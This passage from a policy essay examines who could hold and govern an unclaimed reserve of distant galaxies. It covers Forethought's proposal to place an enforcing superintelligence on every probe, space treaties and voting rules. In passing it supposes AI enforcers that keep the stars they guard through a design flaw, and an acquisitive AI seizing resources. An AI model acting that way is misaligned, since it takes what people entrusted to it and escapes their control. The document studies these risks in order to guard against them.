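Probes that stop to refuel get farther, which leaves less time to send a decision that can still reach all their targets. A probe that keeps up a speed v can go v/c as far as light can, so a decision sent at light speed reaches all the probe's targets if it leaves within about (1 − v/c) × 16.5 billion years. That is 165 million years for a probe at 99% of light speed, 1.65 million at 99.99%, and 16,500 at 99.9999%. A thousand-year reserve would run into trouble only with probes faster than about 99.99999% of light speed, each of which would take hundreds of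 times as much energy to launch as a probe of the same mass at 99%.

Better engineering can't remove this difficulty for galaxies at the edge of reach. A light-speed fleet that waited a thousand years to leave would lose 3,600 galaxies, and no signal sent after that wait could reach them either. A probe already holding one of them would receive news from home ever more slowly, and would never receive news from after the thousand years.

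Such a probe would need standing instructions, for example to treat the galaxy as wilderness or to divide it by a rule fixed at launch. Whoever wrote the instructions would be making the decision that the reserve was meant to postpone, but for fewer than one galaxy in five million. They could also choose not to send those probes.

Receiving replies from probes is a bigger problem than sending them instructions, because replies can return only from the inner eighth of the reachable volume. People could send a decision to a probe farther out, but they would never learn whether it carried out the decision.

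### An enforcer on every probe

If nobody at home can check on a distant settlement, the rules have to travel with the settlers. Forethought's nightwatchman is based on this idea, though Forethought notes that others had thought along similar lines before. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" enforces contracts, protects people and their property, and does nothing else. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI 2040, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A supplement to AI 2040 mentions the nightwatchman idea in passing, and suggests putting a superintelligence on every probe that settles another star, to stop the colony from taking star systems that belong to others.

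Forethought thinks that law enforcement between galaxies can't rely on acting after a crime, as police and courts usually do on Earth. If someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than send a punitive expedition. Forethought notes that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

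Forethought lists three harms that could follow from leaving star systems alone, even if they are much easier to defend than to conquer. Settlers might race for unclaimed matter and burn much of it to go faster. One reckless system might destroy everyone else, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of altered physics expands at light speed and tears apart all the matter it meets. Forethought cites a rough estimate of a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. A cruel system might also create suffering on a vast scale, and its neighbours would be unable to stop it. Each system may be very unlikely to do these things, but Forethought expects that some will, because there are billions of galaxies.

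The nightwatchman therefore enforces a code that requires respect for property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. To do this, it must remain stronger than everyone else in the colony combined. It monitors large industry, audits the use of big computers, and ensures that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it. Any probe leaving for another star must carry a copy of the nightwatchman and comply with whatever rules limit racing. The inhabitants govern themselves in everything else.

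Forethought adds two optional duties. The nightwatchman might collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens. It might also enforce contracts between distant parties who request it. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on something Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy promises the same in return. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for over two million years before he finds out. With a nightwatchman at each end, the two could trust each other. This matters for a reserve because people who expect that they can later trade nearby resources for distant ones have less reason to demand the right share now.

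If everyone votes for a new prohibition, or somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe, a message goes out and every nightwatchman updates its code. Forethought doesn't specify who would vote or how. It also concedes that the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving updates, though it expects people to have found most of the physical dangers before they leave the solar system.

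For that reason, among others, Forethought would rather delay the launch, to give people time to reflect on the rules and see which dangers technology creates. Very slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, could go earlier because they pose no threat. Every probe that could win a race for territory would need its nightwatchman from the start, since a colony that had grown for long enough might outrun or overpower one sent later.

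The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once people have settled everything in reach and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others. Forethought suggests that most lives might be lived after that point. But the nightwatchmen would then no longer police suffering inside each galaxy. Gravity will hold the Milky Way and its neighbours together forever, so this reason for switching off would never apply to nightwatchmen there.

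As it stands, the code would not protect a reserve, because a rule against taking other people's property does not cover a star that nobody owns. The founders would have to add that no one gains title by arriving first, and that the nightwatchman admits only owners named by an agreed procedure. In other ways an empty system is easier to guard, because it has no inhabitants to watch or outgun.

### How the enforcers could fail

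Forethought calls its own proposal a lock-in event. A code that forbids too much or is too hard to change could permanently stop moral progress, and Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. But people will find ways around a code that forbids too little, and if it is too easy to change, somebody will change it for their own ends.

The danger of a coup is acute in a reserve, because a probe that hands over its star on instructions from home will also hand it to a dictator who has captured the body that sends them. The founders could require several independent groups to approve each transfer, which would make a coup harder but slow down honest decisions. They could also design the probe to reject some instructions, such as one that gives every star to a single owner. But each such limit takes a choice away from the people the reserve is meant for.

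Another risk is a design flaw, which would affect every colony at once and leave the flawed machines stronger than anyone who noticed. Forethought suggests building several different designs that all enforce the same code. Whether this helps depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Using one design everywhere gives a 1% chance of losing everything, while using ten gives a nearly 10% chance that at least one is flawed. If the flaw leads a nightwatchman to keep the stars it guards, people lose about a tenth of them, which is better than a small chance of losing all. If the flaw lets somebody trigger vacuum decay, one bad design is enough to destroy everything, so ten designs are almost ten times as dangerous as one.

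The third drawback is surveillance. The nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it, which might mean monitoring every large factory in every system. Some people would find life under such a machine worse even if it behaved gently. Forethought would vary the strictness of enforcement, tolerating a little tax evasion but stopping anyone from coming close to causing vacuum decay. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with these powers, because tools for catching terrorists can also be used against dissidents.

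The plan depends on AI systems that provably enforce a precise code and do nothing else. Forethought thinks people will probably be able to build them, but says it would probably oppose the plan if such strong guarantees turn out to be impossible. Nobody can give these guarantees today for any advanced AI system. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal, would put a similar AI at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China to prevent a race to superintelligence, which might give people some experience with such systems on Earth first.

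Ensuring that the probes will honour the trust matters more than launching them early. Launching a century earlier would save about one part in 55 million of the reachable universe from being lost to cosmic expansion. If the hurry raised the chance of a fatal flaw in every probe by more than that, it would do more harm than good. Rival civilisations approaching at the speeds some models suggest would raise the saving to at most one part in 1.3 million, still far less than the risk most engineers would accept in a new aircraft. Physical loss alone therefore can't justify launching before the design is ready. The stronger reason to launch early is that a star with a loyal guard is harder for a squatter to take than an empty one.

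### The case for holding no ground

A more radical view is that nobody should settle other star systems, with or without a trustee. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that spreading out protects humanity from asteroids and nuclear wars but exposes it to anything that can destroy a galaxy. Stone's list includes vacuum decay, self-copying machines that hunt down life, hostile superintelligence, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

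The argument turns on repetition. If each of N star systems has a small chance p per century of setting off such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so within n centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × n)

If each of 100 billion settled systems has a one in a trillion chance of failure per century, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in the first century and over 99% after 5,000 years. Good intentions on average don't help, because one failure is enough. Stone thinks somebody would most likely cause it on purpose, to end suffering they saw no other way to stop.

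Stone also guesses how likely each danger is to be real and able to end a galactic civilisation. Vacuum decay gets 50% and strange matter 16% (a 20% chance that it is possible, times an 80% chance that it would be fatal). If the guesses were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten dangers is both real and fatal would be over 99%. Without self-copying machines, superintelligence and aliens, it would fall to 74%, and also lowering vacuum decay to 25% would bring it to about 61%.

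A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks most of these dangers are either ones people could defend against, such as the self-copying machines, or ones that depend on shaky physics. That seems right for much of the list, but a single danger with no defense is enough for Stone's conclusion, and nobody can yet rule out vacuum decay.

Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have solved the problem, and sets six conditions for a solution. The governing system must spread ahead of settlers or along with them. It must be impossible to overthrow or evade. It must know every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering, detect any activity that leads to either, and have the power to stop it. Stone remarks that these middle conditions more or less describe God. Finally, the system must be able to deal with alien civilisations.

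A fleet of caretakers for the trust would consist of armed, self-copying machines, which Stone rates as certainly possible and 75% likely to be able to end a galactic civilisation. On this view, an empty reserve is the safest kind, because inspectors would have only one solar system to watch.

Second, the formula assumes that the systems act independently, and identical caretakers in empty systems don't. If their programming never leads them to trigger a disaster, none of them will, but if it does, they will probably do so in many systems at once. The danger therefore depends mainly on whether one design is safe, rather than on 100 billion separate chances of disaster. Armstrong and Sandberg also give a reason to expect the caretakers to stay uniform, which is that a fleet launched directly at its targets reaches every star within two or three generations of copies, leaving little room for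 the machines' aims to drift. Stone's argument therefore counts much more heavily against billions of self-governing colonies than against caretakers, though it would apply in full once the caretakers handed the systems over to people who then went their own ways.

The weakness of a ban is that it has to work every time. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a group trying to escape could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that no pursuer could catch up once anyone noticed. They think the best way to prevent this is to get there first. If caretakers were already in place, one successful breakout would do less damage than it would to an empty reserve.

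A slow craft that escaped would matter less than a fast one. Stone thinks any interstellar mission launched in the next couple of decades would travel far below light speed. Later, faster missions could probably catch up with its settlers and invite them to join the common system, though well-defended settlers might refuse. Forethought's warning about sending enforcers too late also concerns craft that could win a race for territory, not very slow ones.

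Caution could also go too far. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to the philosopher Torres, who had argued that settling space would make conflict and suffering worse. The paper accepts that planners should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but it finds the picture of endless war unpersuasive and warns that people who believe it may delay or prevent human flourishing in space. A delay of a few centuries would sacrifice little. But Stone's ban would last until people had a system that could foresee every possible disaster, and since no one can prove that a list of unknown dangers is complete, its supporters would always have a reason to keep it.

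## Who could hold the reserve

Someone has to decide when to open the reserve and who gets what, whether it stays empty or fills with caretaker machines. Nobody has that power today, so the ban on claiming territory in space creates a reserve that no one is in charge of.

### The treaty of 1967

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) forbids member countries to appropriate any part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty, using a place or occupying it. The ban has no distance limit, so it covers a galaxy ten billion light-years away as well as the Moon.

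Article I leaves all of this open for every country to explore and use. O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, concludes that Article II makes outer space a common-pool resource in law. Such a resource, like a fishing ground, is hard to fence off, and each user can deplete it for the others. Villages that sustain a fishing ground for generations usually have someone who sets catch limits and fines people who exceed them. The space treaty gives no one this role. A country that expects another's project to interfere with its own can request consultations, but the treaty provides no further procedure.

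The other duties apply to each country separately. Each must authorise and supervise its own companies in space, and pay for damage that its launches do to other countries. Each also keeps jurisdiction over the craft on its register, and whoever builds something on a celestial body still owns what they built. A company that covered an asteroid with machines would therefore own the machines but not the rock, though the machines could still keep others from using the rock.

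To open the reserve, the treaty's members would have to amend it, and an amendment that a majority accepts binds only the countries that accept it. If some 60 countries agreed on a fair division of the galaxies, the United States and China could lawfully ignore the agreement. Any member can also leave on a year's notice, and a probe it launched after that would not breach the treaty. There is a respectable argument, though, that the ban on claims has become customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

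### A promise to decide later

The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (the Moon Agreement) comes closer to a deliberate reserve. It declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bars everyone, including companies, from owning minerals still in the ground. In Article 11, the members promise to set up an international system for exploiting those minerals when exploitation "is about to become feasible". Until then, scientific missions may take what they need to support themselves. The agreement also covers the other planets and the asteroids, but nothing outside the solar system.

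Article 11 also lists aims for the future system, including orderly development and equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. It doesn't specify how large anyone's share would be.

Few countries have joined the Moon Agreement. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1979, but it did not have the five members it needed to enter into force until 1984. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer 2022) counts 18 members in January 2018, none of which launches its own astronauts. A United Nations paper gave the same number a year later. Saudi Arabia has since left.

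American companies and space enthusiasts lobbied hard against the agreement. They feared that common heritage would rule out secure property rights. They also feared an international mining enterprise that would compete with private firms, like the one diplomats were then planning for the ocean floor. The agreement contains no such enterprise, and its defenders complain that the critics misread it. But a country with rockets did have something to lose by joining, because it would have accepted a duty to share on terms that countries without rockets would help write later. Countries without rockets had little to gain from a treaty among themselves, since it would not bind anyone able to mine.

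People who couldn't take something anyway are the most willing to promise to divide it later. The Moon Agreement is also some evidence that countries don't find distant questions easier to settle. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed out of it even though nobody was close to mining the Moon in 1979.

The agreement also fails to give anyone the job of announcing that exploitation is about to become feasible. A third of the members can request a review conference, and a majority must consent. The agreement has 17 members, so nine could start the talks, but the result would not bind any country that launches its own astronauts.

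### What counts as taking

Some countries have settled part of the question in their own laws. A 2015 American law entitles citizens who recover a space resource to own, transport, use and sell it, though Congress specified that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, as have Japan and the United Arab Emirates. These laws are usually compared to the rules for fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water.

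The comparison with fishing works for a shipload of ice but fails once machines can take everything. A company that ground up a whole asteroid and sold the metal would have owned only the metal, but the asteroid would be gone. By the same reasoning, the first arrivals at another star could use up its planets and hydrogen without claiming any territory. Banning only the ownership of places would not prevent this, so the founders of a reserve would have to limit extraction as well.

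The Artemis Accords, which NASA and its partners launched in 2020, have spread the American reading. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They also accept safety zones around working sites, where others should give notice and coordinate before they approach. These zones are meant to be temporary. The accords are a political commitment without legal force, and more than 60 countries had signed them by February 2026, according to the Emirates News Agency. China and Russia have announced a rival lunar programme with its own rules, as 80,000 Hours notes. Both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that is working on the terms for a joint space council, according to Outlook India's *BRICS Unites on Fair Critical Minerals and Peaceful Space Cooperation* (2026).

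A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to write rules for everyone by drafting principles for space resources. The group's page, UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, lists three updated drafts between July and December 2025. The July draft, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), repeats the ban on appropriation and puts a great deal of disputed wording in square brackets. One bracketed passage would deny the principles any legal force. Another would leave solar energy out of the definition of space resources, although sunlight is nearly all the energy that a first allocation could divide. One member proposed a special international body to make sure that countries comply. Another member's text would have countries apply the principles voluntarily,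 and describes the Artemis Accords favorably.

Steven Freeland, the group's chair, reported on its progress in April 2026, in a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. He and his vice-chair were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September. The group would then hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and try to reach consensus by 2027. In another United Nations transcript from the session, a delegation calls the present legal framework effective and sees no need for further binding agreements.

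Even complete success would therefore produce only recommendations about minerals. Leiden University's *Draft building blocks*, an earlier plan for an international framework, limited that framework to the solar system. Neither text contains a procedure for allocating other stars.

### Five possible holders

A reserve needs more than a ban on claims. Someone must have the authority to open it, and someone must be able to complain when the holder misbehaves. The reserve also needs money and a way to take account of people who don't exist yet.

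| Holder | Who can open the reserve | Who can sue | Who pays | Who acts for unborn people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Whoever arrives first | No one, though countries can ask for consultations | No one | No one |
| A group of leading states | Its largest members, by agreement or weighted vote | Members, if they have agreed on a court | Members' space and defence budgets | Members' own governments |
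| A universal body | All countries by consensus, or perhaps two-thirds of them | Countries that have accepted a court | Dues and licence fees | A guardian, if the members appoint one |
| A trust | The trustees, within terms that only a court can vary | Any beneficiary | An endowment | A guardian whom a court appoints |
| An AI trustee | Whoever its instructions name | No one, unless its builders include a way to appeal | It collects its own energy | The AI, by predicting what they would want |

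Leaving nobody in charge has worked so far. It costs nothing, and there is no office for anyone to capture or bribe. The closest thing to a breach was in 1976, when Colombia and several other equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, and other countries ignored them. But countries have left the galaxies alone because they can't reach them. The arrangement will fail once a country can, since no one has the job of stopping it.

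A group of leading states would be better placed than a body of all states to stop an unauthorized launch toward the reserve, because its members would own most of the launchers and most of the telescopes that could spot a launch. It could also act quickly, since two or three governments can sign an agreement in months that 190 would debate for decades. Such groups often weight votes by size. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%, so it can block any of them alone. In a space group with similar rules, the reserve would open when the largest members agreed, and they would gain most from dividing it among themselves.

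*Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Spain and Portugal split the lands outside Europe, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. It warns that groups in power may bargain over the long-term future just as hastily, with poor knowledge and outdated moral ideas. The two crowns made their deal in 1494, six years before the Portuguese landed in Brazil. France, England and the Netherlands never accepted it and took colonies where they could. A reserve held by a few states could fail in the same way if outsiders caught up with them, and if none did, the holders could keep the reserve for themselves.

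A universal body would have a better claim to act for everyone alive, but it would struggle to reach decisions. The UN space committee works by consensus and has about 100 members. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a good plan, the chance that all would accept it would be about 37%. The Secure World Foundation reports that delegates at the committee's 2026 session could not agree on how to replace one disputed term, because China and several others wanted to keep explicit references to developing countries. A working group on sustainability could not agree on its work plan.

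Majority voting is quicker but raises the question of whether to count countries or people. In the UN General Assembly every country has one vote, and two-thirds of the countries can contain less than a tenth of the world's people. A rule requiring both two-thirds of countries and two-thirds of the world's population would be fairer but harder to satisfy.

Some universal bodies do work, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits under a binding treaty that its members revise at a conference every few years. In November 2026 its highest decision-making body passed its first resolution on lunar exploration, according to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026), and ten countries have already filed for frequencies on or around the Moon. Countries mostly comply because a transmitter that ignores the rules also suffers interference,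 but a country that seized a galaxy would suffer no similar harm.

### Trustees and machines

Lawyers developed the trust for property whose owners can't look after it themselves. A trustee may not profit from the job without permission and must be fair to both present and future beneficiaries. Beneficiaries can take a bad trustee to court, which can appoint a replacement.

Under English law, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and share out the property if they are all adults and agree. If some of them are not born yet, a court has to consent on their behalf, and under a 1958 Act it may do so only if the change benefits them. If the same rule applied to a reserve, a unanimous vote of everyone alive could divide the galaxies only if a court also found that the division benefited people not yet born.

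Much depends on who can sue the holder. South Africa held South West Africa under a mandate from the League of Nations, which was a kind of trust, and Ethiopia and Liberia sued over how it was treating the territory. In 1966 the judges of the International Court of Justice split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal right of their own to enforce the mandate. The people who lived there couldn't sue, because only states can appear before that court. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990. The Supreme Court of the Philippines was more generous in 1993, when it let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn.

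The founders would also have to decide how to pay the trustee. A trustee paid from mining rents has a reason to license more mines, and one paid a commission on each release has a reason to release early. A fixed endowment from the first allocation removes both incentives, though it might run out. The trust's duration is also a problem. English law limits most private trusts to 125 years so that the dead can't control property forever, and only charities may continue indefinitely. A thousand-year reserve would need a similar exemption.

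The trust's main weakness is that it depends on a power stronger than the trustee to enforce the court's rulings. Someone who manages a family's money obeys the judge because the state will enforce the ruling. If a judge ordered a superpower to leave a star system, there might be nobody able to force it out.

An AI trustee would enforce the reserve itself, like the nightwatchman. Its builders would have to choose whether it only guards unowned star systems or also decides who gets them. Forethought prefers a narrow guard and contrasts it with a "sovereign" AI that would make all the important decisions in each star system, taking away people's freedom. One of the creators of the AI Futures Project's scenario would delegate more. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, this person says that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the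 hard problems of dividing space, and that people should mostly hand those problems over. They concede that making AIs this competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

An AI might represent unborn people better than a human guardian, because it could try to predict what they would want. A commenter in that discussion suggests simulating many ways a person's views might develop and acting only on wishes that turn up across the simulations. A trustee like this would open the reserve only for purposes that very different later societies would all endorse, and no such purposes may exist. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on founding documents for superintelligence, also raises the question of how such a document could avoid resting purely on human interests. Whoever drafted the trustee's instructions would have to answer that question before the machine left.

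If a machine stronger than everyone around it held the reserve, nobody could dismiss it the way a court can dismiss a human trustee. If its instructions were to obey only one group, that group would in effect control the reserve.

A reserve could combine several of these arrangements. The leading states will probably control launches at first, regardless of any treaty, so they could police departures from the solar system. A universal body could vote on opening the reserve, and a court could hear complaints from beneficiaries. Machines on site could accept only instructions that both the body and the court had approved.

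### Rules that are hard to change

The more approvals a change needs, the safer the reserve is from a raid and the harder it is to correct a mistake in its terms. 80,000 Hours cites the United States Constitution as a hopeful precedent, since it has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. An amendment needs the consent of three-quarters of the states, which has helped protect freedom of speech. But the founders also ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and it took a civil war to get an amendment that ended slavery.

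Suppose a council of 100 members holds the reserve. Let R be the largest number who might band together to divide it among themselves. Let H be the number who would refuse any release, however fair, because they like things as they are or hope for a bribe. A threshold of T votes stops the raid and still allows a good release only if

R < T ≤ 100 − H

If R is 65 and H is 20, any threshold from 66 to 80 works. If R is 70 and H is 35, no threshold works, because stopping the raid takes a threshold of at least 71 and a good plan can get at most 65 votes.

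Founders can't know these numbers in advance, and the numbers will change. But they can make a raid harder by requiring the same majority in two votes held 20 years apart. Suppose that each of 70 plotters has a one in five chance of being replaced by an honest successor before the second vote. On average 56 plotters would be left, and a threshold of 65 would stop the plot more than 99% of the time. A good plan could still reach 65 votes both times, since honest successors would support it too. The delay does much less against a plot by governments that replace their delegates with equally loyal ones.

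### Hard to open, easy to stop

The founders could also set different thresholds for opening the reserve and for stopping a release. Giving a galaxy to the wrong owner is close to permanent, whereas ten years of needless delay lose about 36 galaxies out of 20 billion. A rule for the council of 100 could look like this:

| Decision | Votes needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release part of the reserve | 75 | Titles become valid after 20 years |
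| Suspend a release during those 20 years | 30 | Ten years' delay |
| Suspend it a second time | 40 | Ten more years |
| Suspend it again | 51 | Ten more years each time |
| Change any of these rules | 75, twice, 20 years apart | Permanent until the next change |

Suppose the council votes 78 to 22 in 2140 to give an equal share of the nearest thousand galaxies to everyone on a public register, including digital minds. In 2152 investigators find that one company has registered 40 billion nearly identical copies of its staff. Stopping the release takes 30 votes, so the 22 opponents need eight members to change their minds. If they succeed, the council has ten more years to repair the register, and nobody holds a valid title yet. If stopping a release took 75 votes, as approving one does, the company could keep its shares with the support of only 26 members.

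Suspending a release takes 30 votes because passing one takes 75, which leaves at most 25 opponents. If 25 votes were enough to suspend a release, the losing side could reopen every decision, and the true threshold for a release would be higher than 75. At 30, at least five people who voted for the release must have changed their minds, unless the membership has changed. The rising thresholds limit obstruction, since 30 members can delay a release by ten years and 40 can delay it by 20, but stopping it permanently takes a majority.

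Such a council could also give unborn people a voice, without guessing how they would vote, by appointing a guardian who has no vote on releases but can suspend each one once. This would limit the harm a bad guardian could do. But the living might get rid of the guardian. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to examine bills and ask for time to comment on them, and let the post lapse when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. The guardian's office would therefore need the same protection as the voting rules.

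Making releases easy to suspend is a good idea only if the reserve is fairly safe while people argue. At the earlier illustrative risk of one in a thousand a year, a 20-year delay would add about a 2% chance of losing everything still in the reserve, and preventing one badly flawed release could well be worth that risk. At one in a hundred a year, the added chance would be 18%, and the founders would do better to make releases much harder to suspend.

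## Why a reserve invites seizure, and what could protect it

Whether founders can safely delay the decision for long depends on the seizure hazard, the yearly chance of losing the reserve. Economists and political scientists have long studied why people fight over things nobody owns, and their work suggests what would raise or lower this hazard.

### The cost of an unowned prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock analysed a contest that works like a raffle. Rivals buy as many tickets as they like, and each one's chance of winning is their share of all the tickets. A rival who spends x, when everybody together spends X on a prize worth V, can expect to gain

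V × x/X − x

Rivals keep buying tickets until another dollar's worth adds less than a dollar to their expected winnings. If n equal rivals all do this, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value, for a total of (n − 1)/n. That total is half the prize's value with two rivals, 80% with five, and 99% with a hundred. This spending doesn't make the prize larger, and a sole owner would have spent nothing.

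The reserve is an unusual prize because it is much larger than anything the rivals own. Two powers that had divided the solar system between them could spend at most the solar system on winning the rest of the universe. If twice as many galaxies were twice as good to them, they would spend everything they had. Richer rivals might hold something back. Suppose two owners each have half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty galaxy of the same size. On Tullock's assumptions, each spends a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what they own, and wins half of the new one. Together they end up with 1.5 galaxies, but they would have had two if they had agreed to split the second.

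*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone calculates the odds. In its model, settlers land at a star, build up resources and send out more craft, and an empty star belongs to whoever lands there first. If settlers at the front could still multiply from one generation to the next, some could give up part of that growth to leave sooner or fly farther, and they would pull ahead. Their descendants would form the new front, and this would repeat until nobody had any growth left to give up. At a stable front, each settled star therefore launches many craft, of which on average only one survives to settle another star. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

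Few of these settlers need to be greedy at the start, provided that their values vary, colonies act independently, the process runs long enough, and nobody enforces claims to empty stars. Hanson (2008) later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A reserve is an attempt at such coordination, and Hanson's wildfire scenario might follow if it failed.

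How many resources a settlement race would burn is in dispute. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's settlers hop between nearby stars over many generations, which gives selection time to work, while probes that fly straight to their final galaxies go through only a few generations. But if probes can't reach much farther than about ten times the usual gap between galaxies, each newly settled galaxy will have empty ones within range, and the race can start again.

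Extra fuel also adds less and less speed. Sandberg calculates that if a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

| Share of the mass burned as launch energy | Speed of the probes, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% |
| 73% | 96.3% |
| 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 99.995% |

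Going from the third row to the fourth cuts the number of probes to a tenth and makes them half a percent faster. Over a million light-years, that means arriving about 5,000 years earlier, which can be worth the lost probes in a race where only the first arrival counts. Sandberg expects dust and radiation to set a top speed. Once both sides reach it, neither gains anything from more energy, and they may instead gamble on probes that will probably fail on the way.

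Forethought is unsure whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to waste it in a race like this. If settlers can only collect starlight, most of the star would survive the race, because a thousand years of the Sun's entire output is one part in 15 billion of the energy in its mass. If they can turn matter into energy at will, the race could consume most of the energy they are competing for.

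Even selfish racers might not leave at once. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Hanson also finds cases in which settlers who care only about the race should stay home until growth there slows. Much of the early danger to a reserve may therefore come from rivalry inside the solar system, before anyone tries to leave.

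### When one side expects to fall behind

War destroys things that the winner would have wanted, so two rivals should always be able to find a peaceful split that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason they sometimes don't is that a country that is growing stronger can't bind itself to be generous later. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this problem, in the form of large and rapid shifts in power, also underlies several other explanations of war.

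Suppose two powers are equally strong today, so each would have an even chance of winning the whole reserve in a war. One of them expects its chance to rise to 80% in ten years. A war at either date would set each side back by the equivalent of a tenth of the reserve.

If they fight now, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4 of the reserve. If they wait, the rising side could expect 0.8 − 0.1 from a war, so it won't settle for less than 0.7. The declining side can then get at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it can expect from fighting now.

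| What they do | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Keep the reserve and bargain in ten years | 0.3 at most | 0.7 at least |
| Divide it equally now, and the division lasts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divide it equally now, and the rising side reopens the division later | 0.3 at most | 0.7 at least |

The declining side prefers fighting to waiting whenever the two sides' combined losses from a war would be smaller than the shift in power, which here is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If each side would lose 0.2, the combined loss would be 0.4, and the declining side would rather wait. It would prefer a lasting division to a war, so it would probably demand a division first. The rising side could offer to postpone the division and still share equally, but nothing would make it keep its word once it was stronger.

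A cost of three-tenths of the reserve may sound high, but no war in the solar system would damage distant galaxies. It could cost a large share of the reserve only by leaving nobody able to use it. If the sole cost were a chance that humanity died out, the declining side would gain by fighting whenever that chance was below about 23%. (With a chance p of extinction, fighting now is worth 0.5 × (1 − p), and the best it can hope for from waiting is 0.2 + 0.8p.)

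That conclusion applies only to leaders who value galaxies in proportion to their number and don't care at all about the people who would die. Leaders who benefit less and less from additional resources could get nearly everything they want from the solar system, and trying to seize the reserve would risk that for almost no gain. No government today seems to think in terms of galaxies. An AI system built to acquire as much as possible might, and so might a movement convinced that filling the universe matters more than anything else.

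### Outgrowing everyone without a fight

Power can shift this far without any hostile act. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how. Under ordinary growth, relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow at the same rate it always will be. Advanced AI might change that by letting output buy more labour, in the form of robots and AI systems, which produce more output, which buys still more labour. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. A simple formula for this kind of growth is

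Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start and k is the same for everyone. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Even within that period a modest lead becomes an overwhelming one. The table starts with a rival that has 60% of the two economies' combined output.

| Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller economy in the same time | Larger economy's share |
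|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

If strength in war followed output, this would be a shift of 38 percentage points. The smaller rival would then have a motive to attack early unless the two sides' combined losses from war exceeded 38% of the reserve.

Forethought raises difficulties with its own argument. Countries that trade grow together, so one with 25% of world output would lose out to the other 75% acting as a bloc. A country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and ending trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But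 if output doubled every year, it would recover within two years.

Forethought takes the problem of copying most seriously. Countries behind the frontier can adopt what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the last century. To stay ahead, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and prevent anyone from taking apart its exported robots. Forethought thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest if it made that effort, but doubts that it would. It also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

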